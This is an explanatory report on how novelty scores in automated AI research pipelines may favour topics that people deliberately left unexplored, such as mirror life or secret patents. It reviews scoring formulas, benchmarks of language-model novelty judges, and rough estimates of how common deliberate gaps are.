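# Deliberate research gaps and automated novelty scoring: how to tell whether an unexplored topic was left alone on purpose

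## Literature gaps and the reasons some are left on purpose

A literature gap is a question, or a combination of ideas, on which a search of published work finds little or nothing. Researchers look for such gaps, now partly with software, because a study that fills one is new. In an AI scientist pipeline, language models propose research ideas, check them against the literature, run studies and write them up. The check may include a novelty score, which is a number or verdict for how far an idea differs from published work. But some gaps are deliberate, meaning that people chose not to do the work, or did it and chose not to publish. A score that depends only on published papers may rank deliberate gaps as high as, or higher than, questions that nobody has got round to asking.

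### Mirror life

A clear recent case comes from biology. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA and RNA from right-handed components. Chemists can make some of these molecules in mirror-image form. A mirror organism would be made entirely of such molecules, but nobody has created one.

In December 2024, 38 scientists working in nine countries published *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* in the journal *Science*. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued that mirror bacteria could evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and could spread like an invasive species with few natural predators. They recommended a ban on research that aims to create such bacteria, and asked funders to declare that they would not support it, unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

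Some of the signatories were giving up their own plans in a field that already had researchers and funding. Adamala and Glass recall in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they started work on a mirror cell around 2018. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the group also includes recipients of a $3 million grant that the US National Science Foundation awarded in 2019 to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells".

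Research continues on topics close to the missing experiments, and the signatories want it to. They propose no new restrictions on making mirror-image proteins and nucleic acids for drugs, and they think much of the work on synthetic cells of ordinary handedness should continue. Workshop proceedings from the US National Academies cover mirror molecules as drugs, diagnostics, biosensors, materials and a medium for data storage. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* proposes an optical method of detecting mirror life in case the restraint fails.

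As of late 2026, the restraint has limited official force. In July, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly work that makes a biological agent more dangerous, and a footnote includes creating mirror organisms in that category. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gave mid-November as the start date, and federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance. Stopping privately funded work would take further legislation. Purely computational research remains allowed unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns, so the prohibition mostly doesn't apply to a computational pipeline until someone proposes to make an organism it designed.

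Other restraints are voluntary or only proposed. Some private funders, including Renaissance Philanthropy, have pledged not to fund work towards mirror organisms. United Nations University summarises a brief in which the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers ask for a global forum to define "red lines". *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) urges American policymakers to start on legislation and treaties now because both take so long. Much of the restraint therefore still depends on scientists and funders keeping their word. Mirror organisms remain hypothetical, and in November *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) put their possible creation 10 to 30 years away.

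Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe two of the usual measures of novelty. One is a missing link between two concepts in a knowledge graph, which is a map that joins concepts where papers connect them. The other is the distance between a new item and the known ones. Mirror-image molecules and self-replicating synthetic cells, for example, both have active literatures and improving tools, but no paper reports a mirror cell. A program that looks for research opportunities by counting papers would rate the combination as an excellent opening, and the counts would not show that the researchers best placed to pursue it have declined to.

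But the result depends on what the program counts. Since December 2024, many papers have mentioned the two concepts together because they discuss whether anyone should combine them. A program that counts any joint mention as a link would rate the idea as familiar, but only by luck, since the rating would have nothing to do with the reason for the gap. If the program instead checked whether anyone had reported the experiment, it would rate the idea as new.

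### Where the novelty check sits

Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, divide research automated with language models into eight stages: generating ideas, collecting and summarising earlier work, writing code and running experiments, turning the results into tables and figures, drafting the paper, reviewing the draft, replying to reviews and revising, and converting the paper into posters, slides or web pages. The order is loose, since a critical review can lead to more experiments.

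The novelty check comes near the start, and Kong and colleagues treat the assessment of novelty and feasibility as part of idea generation. In outline, the program turns an idea into search queries, compares the idea with the papers it finds, and assigns a score. The pipeline can then drop or rework ideas that score low. The scoring formulas differ a good deal between systems. Later stages deal with whether the code runs, whether the results support the text, and whether the paper would survive review. No stage in the list involves finding out why nobody had done the study before.

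The volume of automated research adds to the problem. Kong and colleagues cite one system, FARS, that produced 100 papers in 228 hours, and another, The AI Scientist, that wrote papers for about $15 each. A person supervising output at that rate would struggle to read every idea, let alone look into its history.

It is also often unclear how a system checks novelty. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, reviewed the published descriptions of 24 runnable systems and found that only 38% reported any method for verifying novelty. The figure is rough because their coders agreed less often about novelty than about simpler items such as released code, and some systems may check novelty without their developers describing how. Still, anyone auditing a pipeline will probably have to ask its developers how it checks novelty. Krenn and Champion point out that a language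 model used to judge novelty brings its own bias towards one particular idea of what counts as new.

### Five reasons for a gap

A literature search can find nothing on a topic for different reasons. Five of them matter for a novelty score, and one is that researchers deliberately left the topic alone.

Another reason for a gap is neglect, when someone could have answered the question but nobody got round to it. Mirror biology had such a gap until 2024. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), scientists had talked informally about the risks of mirror life for decades, but nobody assessed them thoroughly until building it began to look possible. A novelty score ought to find overlooked studies like that assessment, but it was so close in topic to the experiments its authors went on to advise against that distance in the literature would hardly have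 separated the two.

Some gaps are intractable, either because attempts to fill them failed or because the means to answer the question are missing. Others remain because people could do the work, and may have considered it, but see no point. Most possible pairs of scientific concepts are presumably unexplored for this reason, and nobody writes a paper to explain why they skipped one.

Finally, a topic may look unexplored because the search missed published work. The paper may be in another language, in a journal outside the index, or worded differently from the query. For example, a chemist may write "enantiomer" where the query had "mirror-image molecule".

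A gap can have several of these reasons at once, as mirror life shows. Mirror bacteria are deliberately absent from the laboratory, but they would be absent in 2026 anyway, since Adamala and colleagues judged the capability to be at least a decade away and dependent on large investments and major technical advances. Low value is also part of the explanation. WHO finds few foreseeable benefits beyond curiosity and technical ambition, because chemical synthesis could supply the useful molecules without the organism. Restraint has therefore removed from today's literature only the intermediate results that programmes aimed at a mirror cell might have reported by now. An auditor who asks for a gap explanation, meaning a stated and evidenced reason why the literature has no answer, should be ready to receive several reasons and should then ask which of them would have been enough alone.

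### Three kinds of deliberate gap

Deliberate gaps differ in whether anybody already has the answer.

Sometimes researchers do the work and then withhold the results. Governments classify some results, legally restricting them to cleared readers, as with fission research during the Second World War. Companies keep others as trade secrets. A proposal in such an area can look entirely new in a literature search even though someone has already done the work. An outsider may be unable to discover this, because the records about withheld work are partly closed too. Under the US policy of July 2026, for example, research institutions must tell their main federal funder each year about any dangerous gain-of-function work they do with other money. The US government will treat those reports as proprietary business information where appropriate. It will also omit anything that might compromise national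 security from its annual public report on the projects it reviews.

A moratorium is an agreed or imposed halt to a line of research, for a time or indefinitely. The halt that Adamala and colleagues asked for is one example, and the American funding prohibition is another, within its scope. The question may be well known, and a public call to leave it alone makes it better known, but the experiment would still produce knowledge that no one has. A high novelty score is correct about that but carries no information about the halt.

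Self-censorship is a researcher's own decision not to study or publish something for fear of harm or of consequences. It can happen without a meeting and may leave no document. If Adamala and Glass had dropped their mirror cell in 2019 and told nobody, the journals would lack the same experiments they lack now, along with any article explaining why. When a researcher avoids the work altogether, the result would be new to everyone, just as it would be under a moratorium. Work that a researcher finishes but doesn't publish is withheld work, whatever the motive, because at least one person knows the answer.

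A pipeline that takes up an idea from withheld work repeats existing research and may publish what a government or company had kept secret. If the topic was under a moratorium or had been avoided, the pipeline may make a real discovery that informed people had decided they were better off without.

### Deliberate does not mean justified

People who left a topic alone on purpose may have been wrong to do so. A trade secret may protect only a profit margin, and a scientist may stay silent to protect a career. Even the case against mirror life is less settled than the list of signatories suggests. Asimov Press observes that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the 300-page technical report behind the *Science* article, and some scientists consider a ban premature. Infection Control Today reported that infectious-disease and biosafety experts have objected to the American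 policy as a whole, arguing that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

More evidence will not always end such disputes. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, an essay by inaugural members of the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, recounts years of argument over risky experiments with pathogens. Well-informed people often failed to agree, because how much risk a benefit is worth is a question of values. Calling a gap "deliberate" therefore describes how it came to exist and leaves open whether it should be filled. Similarly, Chesterton's fence, the advice to learn why a fence stands before removing it, still allows a person to remove the fence.

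### The claim and its two questions

Novelty scores may steer AI scientist pipelines towards deliberate gaps because they reward thin literature. Mirror life makes this plausible, but a single example picked for its clarity cannot show how often it happens. We need to know whether deliberate gaps make up a larger share of the top-scoring ideas than of all the candidates, and whether a system can recognise a deliberate gap.

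Whether novelty scores favour deliberate gaps and whether a pipeline can recognise those gaps are separate questions. Even if scores do not favour deliberate gaps, a pipeline that proposes thousands of ideas will probably produce some in restricted areas, meaning topics under a moratorium, classification, a funding ban or a stated norm against the work. It would need to recognise those ideas. If scores strongly favour deliberate gaps but the gaps are easy to recognise, a filter after the novelty check could remove most of the problem.

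The filter would have to be fairly precise. A pipeline that avoided every topic with few papers would avoid deliberate gaps, but it would be useless for research because neglected gaps also have few papers. Krenn and Champion already worry that artificial scientists will develop blind spots, areas they leave unexplored because of hidden biases in their design, and a crude filter would create more blind spots.

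## Finding out what a novelty score rewards

Nearly all novelty scores start from published text and its citations, but they differ in how they turn that material into a number or a verdict. A deliberate gap can therefore be rated more novel under one score than under another.

### A search followed by a verdict

The AI Scientist pipeline checks ideas by searching. A language model writes queries for Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, reads the results, and can search again before it decides whether the idea is novel. Wang, Cui and Jiang (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, tested a simpler version. They gave a model the titles and abstracts of the ten papers most relevant to an idea and asked whether the core concepts overlapped:

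score = 0 if the model finds substantial overlap, 1 if it does not

An idea scores 1 by default whenever the search finds no match. Deliberate gaps therefore score 1, but so do neglected gaps, intractable ones, and topics whose main paper uses words that weren't in the query.

The search may well find a statement calling for researchers to stop, but the prompt is only about overlap. A strict judge would still return 1 because the statement does not report the experiment, though a looser judge might count the statement as overlap and return 0.

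### Distance from the nearest paper

Other scores use an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. In its simplest form:

novelty = 1 − highest similarity to any published paper

In a made-up example, researchers agreed to stop work on topic A, and nobody ever got round to topic B. The nearest paper to each topic has a similarity of 0.70. The formula uses only that similarity, so both topics score 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. A pipeline that keeps every idea above 0.25 keeps both, and one that ranks ideas by score ties them.

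Suppose that topic A once had a closer paper, with a similarity of 0.90, that a government classified before anyone built the index. With that paper in the index, A would score 0.10 and the pipeline would drop it as familiar. Withholding the paper triples A's score to 0.30.

A public warning about a topic can lower the novelty score of proposals to study it. If a published argument against topic A uses that topic's vocabulary, its similarity to a proposal on topic A might be 0.85, which would reduce the proposal's score to 0.15. The papers on the risks of mirror life probably have this effect on proposals to make a mirror cell.

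A better metric of the same type would not remove the problem. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) set out three conditions that any reasonable metric should meet. One is that a paper's score must rise when the papers it is compared with become less relevant to it, such as when the works it cites are removed. This is sensible because novelty only has meaning relative to earlier work. Liu and Zhai do not discuss suppression, but their condition implies that a sound metric must raise an idea's score when somebody withholds the closest research.

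Some systems use variations on the distance formula. AutoResearchClaw, a research pipeline from 2026, compares words instead of embeddings:

novelty = 1 − highest value of (0.7 × keyword overlap + 0.3 × title similarity)

The check takes the highest value over the five most similar papers and ignores any below 0.25. In Liu and Zhai's tests, it gave published AI papers an average of 0.992 out of 1 when it compared them with earlier papers on the same task. Because ordinary papers score so close to the maximum, the score can hardly rank gaps of any kind.

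Another variation treats a deliberate halt quite differently. The Overall Novelty metric, which Wang and colleagues used as a comparison, is

overall novelty = historical distance × contemporary impact ÷ contemporary distance

The historical distance is the average distance to the five nearest abstracts in an older collection, the contemporary distance is the same average for a newer collection, and impact comes from citations. Suppose researchers published on a topic for years and then stopped. Its historical distance might be 0.4 and its contemporary distance 0.8, for a ratio of 0.5. A topic that has just become popular might have the reverse distances, for a ratio of 2. With equal impact, the abandoned topic scores a quarter as much. This formula would therefore steer a pipeline away from some deliberate gaps, but also from any topic that merely went out of fashion.

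### Density compared with the neighbours

*Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey, notes that raw distance makes ideas in crowded fields such as language processing look less novel than ideas in sparse ones such as quantum biology. If researchers have deliberately kept a whole field small, every idea in it may get an inflated novelty score.

Wang and colleagues designed relative neighbour density to correct for this. The program first finds the 100 papers nearest to the idea. It then calculates the average distance from the idea to its 50 nearest papers, and does the same for each of the 100 neighbours. The score is a percentile:

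score = 100 × (neighbours whose average distance is no greater than the idea's) ÷ 100

Despite the method's name, a larger average distance means a more isolated text. If an idea has an average distance of 0.40 and 95 of its neighbours have 0.40 or less, it scores 95. In a field where all papers are roughly equally isolated, an idea with the same average distance might score 50, because only half of its neighbours have 0.40 or less.

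The correction changes which deliberate gaps stand out. When a moratorium has thinned an entire field, an idea there may look ordinary because its neighbours are isolated too. A halt on one question inside a busy field leaves a gap surrounded by dense research, and ideas in such gaps get the highest scores. A neglected question in the same position would score just as high.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on papers from the machine learning conference NeurIPS and the journal *Nature Medicine*, treating recent papers as novel and older, highly cited ones as familiar. The score ranked a random novel paper above a random familiar one about 82% of the time in computer science and 77% in medicine. With the two fields mixed, it did so 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the other methods they tested. These are good results for separating recent work from work with many successors. But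 every example was a published paper, so the test could not include a question that people had declined to pursue.

### Unusual combinations of references

An older family of measures looks at which journals a paper cites together. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, counted how often each pair of journals appeared in the same reference list and compared the count with what they got after shuffling the citations at random:

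z = (observed count − expected count) ÷ standard deviation of the shuffled counts

If chance would produce a journal pair 50 times, with a standard deviation of 10, and the pair occurs only 10 times, its z-score is −4 and the combination is atypical. Uzzi and colleagues treated the low end of a paper's z-scores as a sign of novelty. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) instead looked for journal pairs that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs with little in common.

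When researchers avoid combining two fields, papers cite those fields' journals together less often, so a paper that combines the fields looks more atypical. But journals are a coarse unit. Mirror-image chemistry and synthetic-cell research both appear in general chemistry journals, so a proposal to join them could cite a conventional mix of journals. These measures may therefore miss a deliberate gap. They also need a reference list, which a one-paragraph idea may not have.

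### Surprise under a language model

Wang (2024), in *A Content-Based Novelty Measure for Scholarly Publications*, objected that journal-level measures ignore what a paper actually contains. The alternative is surprisal, which measures how improbable a language model finds each word given the words before it:

surprisal of a word = −log₂ (probability of the word)

A paper's score is the average surprisal of its words, in bits. Wang trained a small model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. Given a passage about quantum physics that ended by proposing a method using "photonic crystals at", the model assigned "low" (as in low temperature) a probability of 0.17, or 2.58 bits, and "room" a probability of 0.05, or 4.42 bits. Researchers usually observe entangled quantum states at low temperature, so the word with the higher score describes the more novel experiment.

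The measure had some success with whole papers. Three experts rated workshop papers on identifying authors from their writing, and the 25 that all three called novel had higher average surprisal than the other 55. But surprisal rises with unusual writing as well as unusual ideas. Eight of the less novel papers also scored above 5 bits, and of those, two were full of mathematical notation, one addressed the reader informally, and three came from a single team with a consistent style of its own.

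A deliberate gap gets a high score here if the model's training text lacks the topic. That text may differ from the research literature. For example, an encyclopaedia may describe at length an experiment that nobody will perform, and a model trained on it would score a proposal for that experiment as unsurprising.

### Missing links in a knowledge graph

Choi (2026), in *ShadowMiner v1*, describes a system that searches for gaps directly. A language model extracts facts from AI papers, such as which method addresses which task and which dataset tests it, and the program joins them into a graph. Fixed rules then look for four kinds of gap:

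- In a matrix gap, other methods for the same task use a dataset that this method lacks.
- In a task transfer, other methods for the same task also address a second task, and this method does not.
- In an ABC transfer, other methods that use the same dataset address a task that this method does not.
- In an unresolved limitation, several methods or tasks share a recorded weakness that no method claims to fix.

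Each gap has a support count. For the first three kinds of gap, this is the number of other methods that already have the missing link. ShadowMiner sorts the gaps by support before passing them to the language model that writes hypotheses.

Support could push some deliberate gaps to the top of the list. Suppose seven techniques address the same problem, and researchers have tried six of them on a certain material but agreed not to try the seventh. The missing link would rank high because the six existing links give it a support of six. If researchers had agreed to avoid the material before any work started, none of the seven techniques would be linked to it, and the rule would find no gap. ShadowMiner reads only AI papers, so how its rules would behave in a field with restricted areas is inferred from their design. An unresolved limitation, meaning a weakness that many papers report and none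 claims to fix, may instead be an intractable gap because the problem is hard.

After generating hypotheses, ShadowMiner searches a wider collection of papers, and a panel of language models labels each hypothesis "exists", "new" or "unclear". The label feeds into an overall quality score, where "new" counts as 5 and "exists" as 1. The system used only literature from before January 2026, and Choi had another language model search for matching papers published later. It found matches for 40 of the 103 hypotheses, including 12 of the 21 labelled "exists" and 24 of the 71 labelled "new".

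The difference is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054) and comes from nine AI topics. Choi suggests, but has not tested, that "exists" marks areas that were already active and would continue to produce papers. If the pattern is real, a "new" label partly predicts that researchers will continue to leave a question alone. The question might be hard, dull or off limits, and the label does not distinguish between these reasons.

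A pipeline can also collect gaps that authors describe in their own papers. *GAPMAP* (Salem, White and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explicit gaps, which authors state outright ("X remains unknown"), from implicit gaps, which a reader must infer. For example, if a compound improves a biological marker in mice, but that marker is a poor guide to human health, nobody knows whether the compound helps patients, even if no author says so. To find implicit gaps, the model must produce a claim, the evidence for it, a sentence connecting the two, and a judgement of whether the claim is more or less probable.

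Language models did fairly well at finding explicit gaps. On biodiversity assessments, the best model reached an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 would mean finding every gap and nothing else. On papers about COVID-19, GPT-5 found 64% of the marked statements and the smallest model found 14%. But explicit extraction relies on authors writing phrases like "remains unknown", so it would tend to miss topics that researchers avoid quietly. Implicit inference could still find such a gap by combining two published results, even though no author had said that anyone should fill it.

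### Generators that avoid the crowd

The methods above compare texts, citations or concepts. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating Science with Human-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, also took account of the researchers. They built a network linking scientists to the topics and materials in their papers, and used it to estimate which discoveries existing experts could easily reach. This improved predictions of future discoveries by up to 400% over models that used research content alone.

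They then turned the method round to find "alien" hypotheses, which look scientifically promising but which people are unlikely to reach soon. In simplified form:

score = (1 − β) × scientific plausibility + β × distance from human experts

A higher β, between 0 and 1, makes the generator propose ideas further from existing researchers' work. The score for a deliberate gap therefore depends on whether the experts who left it still publish on related subjects. The biologists who gave up on mirror cells do, so the idea would count as within easy reach and score low for distance. If they had moved into classified work and stopped publishing, the same idea would seem far from every researcher's work and score high.

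Several later systems instead avoid their own earlier ideas. Choi reviews EvoGens, which mutates and recombines candidate ideas, and IDEAgent, which keeps an archive meant to preserve variety as well as quality. Such methods counter the tendency of language models to repeat a few ideas. They also encourage a system to explore areas new to it, and aiming for variety does not by itself exclude restricted areas.

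### How reliable the judges are

If novelty judges make many mistakes, a pipeline may pursue or drop an idea for reasons unrelated to any gap. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, built the benchmark RINoBench from 1,381 research ideas in papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR in 2022 and 2023. They took the correct scores from the reviewers' novelty ratings, converted to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). Seven language models had to score an idea and justify the score, given the titles and abstracts of about 25 related works on average.

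The best model, GPT-5, scored an F1 of 17.2 out of 100, averaged over the five levels. None of the seven models correctly identified any of the level 1 ideas, though the test set had only 15. The models mostly answered 3 or 4 and were off by about one level on average. Poor retrieval cannot explain these errors, because the models were given the related work. Their written justifications still resembled the reviewers' arguments quite closely, so an auditor should not take a convincing explanation as evidence that the verdict is right.

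Liu and Zhai also give a reason to treat the answers counted as correct with some caution. In their samples of ICLR papers with very high or very low novelty ratings, the rating matched the decision to accept or reject the paper at least 93% of the time, so reviewers seem to mix novelty with general quality. One judge, RAG-Novelty, agreed well with the reviewers. But it agreed just as well when the researchers gave it information about a different paper's related papers instead, so it was apparently rating how good the abstract looked.

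Their own benchmark needs no human ratings. They took 100 papers from each of ten AI research tasks, changed the collection each paper is compared with, and checked whether its score moved in the right direction. The table shows the percentage of papers that passed, with ties counted as failures. Guessing would pass about half of the papers for the systems with fine-grained scores.

| Change to the collection | Score should | Nearest-paper distance | Relative neighbour density | The AI Scientist's check | RAG-Novelty |
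|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy of the paper | fall | 100 | 99 | 70 | 28 |
| Add a paraphrase of it | fall | 99 | 97 | 73 | 26 |
| Spread a quarter of its claims over other papers | fall | 66 | 53 | 50 | 24 |
| Swap in papers from a distant field | rise | 100 | 99 | 89 | 29 |
| Remove the works it cites | rise | 59 | 79 | 64 | 23 |
| Swap the newest earlier papers for later ones | fall | 42 | 36 | 40 | 17 |

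Of these tests, removing a paper's cited works comes closest to imitating suppression. After the removal, three of the four systems raised the score more often than not, and relative neighbour density did so for 79% of papers. The researchers ran The AI Scientist's check on only three of the ten tasks because of its cost.

The table also shows how easily a false gap can arise, because these systems detect copies but have trouble when earlier work covers an idea in pieces. Liu and Zhai confirmed this with 197 cases in which a reviewer had cited a specific earlier work to question a paper's novelty. Adding that work to the collection lowered the nearest-paper score in only 25% of cases and the relative-density score in 34%. OpenNovelty, a slower system that checks claims one by one and cites its evidence, did much better on planted material, finding every exact copy and more than three quarters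 of the scattered claims.

Newer language models have not solved the problem. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, reconstructed 1,434 research questions from 746 recent computer science papers and asked models to propose questions from the same background reading. In 50 cases, two experts judged blind whether the paper's question or the best of five from GPT-5.5 was less obvious. One expert chose the paper's question in 78% of cases and the other in 56%. Given the same task, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose GPT-5.5's question in 82% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 52%.

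The study was small, with fifty cases and two experts who agreed with each other only 60% of the time. Still, the experts specifically complained that many of the generated questions were too narrow and too close to a tweak of one background paper. Embedding distance did not capture this. The authors' questions were slightly closer to the background papers than the generated ones were, though the experts found the authors' questions less obvious. Questions farther from the literature can therefore have less of the quality that experts value.

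Wording may also affect a novelty score. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, searched the abstracts of 99,245 journal articles from the UK's national research assessment for 282 phrases that signal a claim to novelty, such as "the first attempt". In all four broad subject groups, ChatGPT scored abstracts with at least one of these phrases higher for quality, by 0.08 to 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 4. In the health and life sciences, the difference was 0.116 for originality and only 0.002 for rigour.

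The differences are small and do not prove that the phrases caused the higher scores, since papers that claim to be new may really be more novel. Kousha and Thelwall also describe an experiment with 120 conference papers, in which more assertive novelty claims generally raised the scores that AI reviewers gave and more cautious claims lowered them, though not equally for every model. This is a problem for a pipeline that scores its own proposals, because in a restricted area the sentence "no published study has attempted this" would be both true and easy to write. Developers could reduce the effect by removing such phrases before scoring.

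More accurate judges would fix many of these errors, but even a perfect one would still call an experiment under a moratorium new.

### Models trained without hazardous material

Some developers remove dangerous subject matter from the data they use to train a model. When the Arc Institute and its collaborators trained Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences released in 2025, they left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. They reported that the model predicted such sequences poorly, as intended. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out documents on biology with potential for misuse. The models lost much of their knowledge of that subject but kept their general abilities.

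Neither project tested novelty scoring, but the effect of filtering on surprisal is easy to infer from their results. Suppose a model trained on everything would give the words of a well-known but hazardous finding an average surprisal of 2 bits, equivalent to a probability of one in four. If filtering lowers that probability to one in sixteen, the surprisal rises to 4 bits. The score doubles even though the literature hasn't changed, so a known finding looks new. This error would be largest in the areas that the developers considered most dangerous.

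A filtered language model may also lack information about the restriction itself. Documents that explain why researchers stopped a line of work tend to use the same terms as the work, so a filter may remove both. If someone then asked the model whether an idea was new, it could answer yes without a warning. How often this happens would depend on the filter, since a careful one might keep policy documents and remove only technical ones.

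Filtering could also make a generator safer, because a model that knows little about a hazardous subject is less able to propose detailed experiments in it. But the same filtering could make the model a less reliable judge, and many pipelines use one model for both jobs.

Search can supply some of the information missing from the judge's training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt. For a novelty check, the prompt could include a public statement of the moratorium, without any technical material. This doesn't help if the judge relies only on surprisal or on information learned in training. An auditor should therefore ask what the developers removed from the judge's training data, and whether the judge receives any information besides the idea before scoring it.

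## Estimating how many gaps are deliberate

How often a pipeline encounters deliberate gaps depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of all literature gaps that are deliberate. A pipeline would encounter them constantly if the rate were one in ten, while most pipelines would never propose one if it were one in a million. Nobody has measured the rate, but records of secret patents and halted grants, along with surveys of what scientists avoid, give a rough idea of its size.

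### Why nobody has a direct count

Restrictions that work well leave little public evidence to count. In fiscal 2006, for example, the US patent office imposed secrecy orders on 108 inventions. The Federation of American Scientists obtained that total through a freedom of information request but could not find out what the inventions were. Outsiders who know the number of orders therefore can't match them to gaps in the literature.

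There isn't even a total for research avoided through self-censorship. For *Forbidden Knowledge*, Kempner, Perlis and Merz (2005) interviewed scientists about work they had avoided. Merz said of such constraints, "It's hard to measure. We don't know really what's not being done."

The number of gaps is just as problematic, because it depends on how finely a program divides topics. Suppose a program uses 1,000 concepts, which make 499,500 pairs. Papers connect 300,000 of the pairs, and a moratorium covers one of the 199,500 gaps that remain. If the program splits every concept into ten narrower ones, there are about 50 million pairs, and the moratorium covers 100 of them. If the same papers connect 2 million of these pairs, 48 million gaps remain. The base rate of deliberate gaps falls from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 480,000, although neither the literature nor the moratorium has changed.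 Splitting only the concepts near the moratorium would have raised the rate.

The existing records count patent applications, grants, researchers or papers. These units are closer to whole projects than to pairs of concepts, so rates based on them apply best to ideas a researcher might seriously propose. Deliberate gaps must be rarer among all possible combinations of concepts, because nobody has any reason to try most of those combinations.

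### Secret patents

Patents provide the longest run of figures. The US patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret and suspend the application. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) describes how this worked in the Second World War. Examiners referred any application that seemed to concern national defence to staff from four agencies. One agency's recommendation was enough to impose secrecy, but lifting an order early required the other three to agree. By mid-June 1945 the office had issued 11,182 orders, covering about 1 in 25 patent applications. The inventions included radar, cryptography and synthetic materials.

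The office lifted most of the remaining orders on 30 November 1945. By the end of the year fewer than 800 were in force, mostly on nuclear energy. Congress replaced the wartime law with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, and the office has used the power much less since. From 2005 to 2015 it issued 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications, or about 1 in 5,000. The wartime rate was roughly 200 times higher.

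The counts also varied from 2020 to 2024. Those below come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the patent office's figures. The last column assumes 600,000 applications a year, the number in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025).

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders in force at year end | New orders as a share of applications |
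|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 5,915 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 2021 | 61 | 5,976 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6,057 | 1 in 7,000 |
| 2023 | 125 | 6,155 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 2024 | 356 | 6,471 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 2025 | 102 | 6,543 | 1 in 6,000 |

The figures for 2025 are less certain. They come from *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web article evidently updated since its printed date. The video *Your patent sucks* gives the same total in force. Neither source is official, but the figures are consistent, since 6,471 orders plus 102 new ones, minus the 30 that the article counts as removed, equals 6,543.

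IPWatchdog says there are usually about 50 orders a year, which fits 2020 and 2021, but 2024 had 356 new orders. The Navy and the Air Force sponsored 281 of them. The published figures do not explain the jump, and one year is too little to show a trend.

The number of secrecy orders in force matters more for a literature search than the number of new ones, because an invention kept secret since long ago is still missing from the literature. An order lasts one year, but the government can keep renewing it (Federal Register, 2025). Applicants filed roughly 12 million patent applications from 2005 to 2025, so the 6,543 orders in force come to about 1 for every 1,800 applications. The true share is lower, because many of the orders date from before 2005 and the total leaves out applications from those earlier years.

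Many of these orders also restrict less than the word "secrecy" suggests. Of the 356 new orders in 2024, 145 were the type that blocks only publication or disclosure amounting to unlawful export, and 94 were the type for classified information. None fell on private inventors. *Your patent sucks* counts 18 orders on private inventors in 2025 and explains that secrecy orders rarely affect people who have neither government contracts nor an invention that interests the government.

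The patent rate could understate or overstate how many gaps are deliberate. It leaves out classified research that nobody tried to patent, and inventions whose owners didn't apply for a patent because they wanted to avoid a secrecy order. It may also count orders that left no gap because someone else published the same idea independently. Gross found that wartime secrecy largely kept new technical terms out of print, so at least some orders did create gaps.

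### Halted research

A moratorium can stop much of a narrow field while barely affecting science as a whole. In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments meant to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Researchers had already voluntarily halted similar work on H5N1 bird flu in 2012–2013. The main funder of such research was the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of the National Institutes of Health. *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* (Shea, 2014), a briefing for Congress, reports that the institute sent letters about the 2014 pause to at least 14 institutions, which held 18 grants or contracts between them.

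NIAID alone issued 1,008 grants in fiscal 2013. Dividing 18 by 1,008 gives 1.8%, but the 18 include contracts and probably grants from several years, while the 1,008 are one year's grants. The 18 were therefore probably a smaller share of all NIAID's active projects, and a much smaller share of all American biology. Shea concluded that the effect was probably concentrated in a narrow field, and noted that federal funding moratoria were fairly uncommon.

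A halted project also differs slightly from a deliberate gap. One project may contain several questions, and some researchers will have dropped ideas without applying for money, so 18 is too low a count of unanswered questions. But the halt was incomplete, because agencies could exempt urgent work case by case. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reports that NIAID kept funding what the magazine regards as gain-of-function research on coronaviruses during the pause. It adds that the review panel that took over in 2017 examined only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them.

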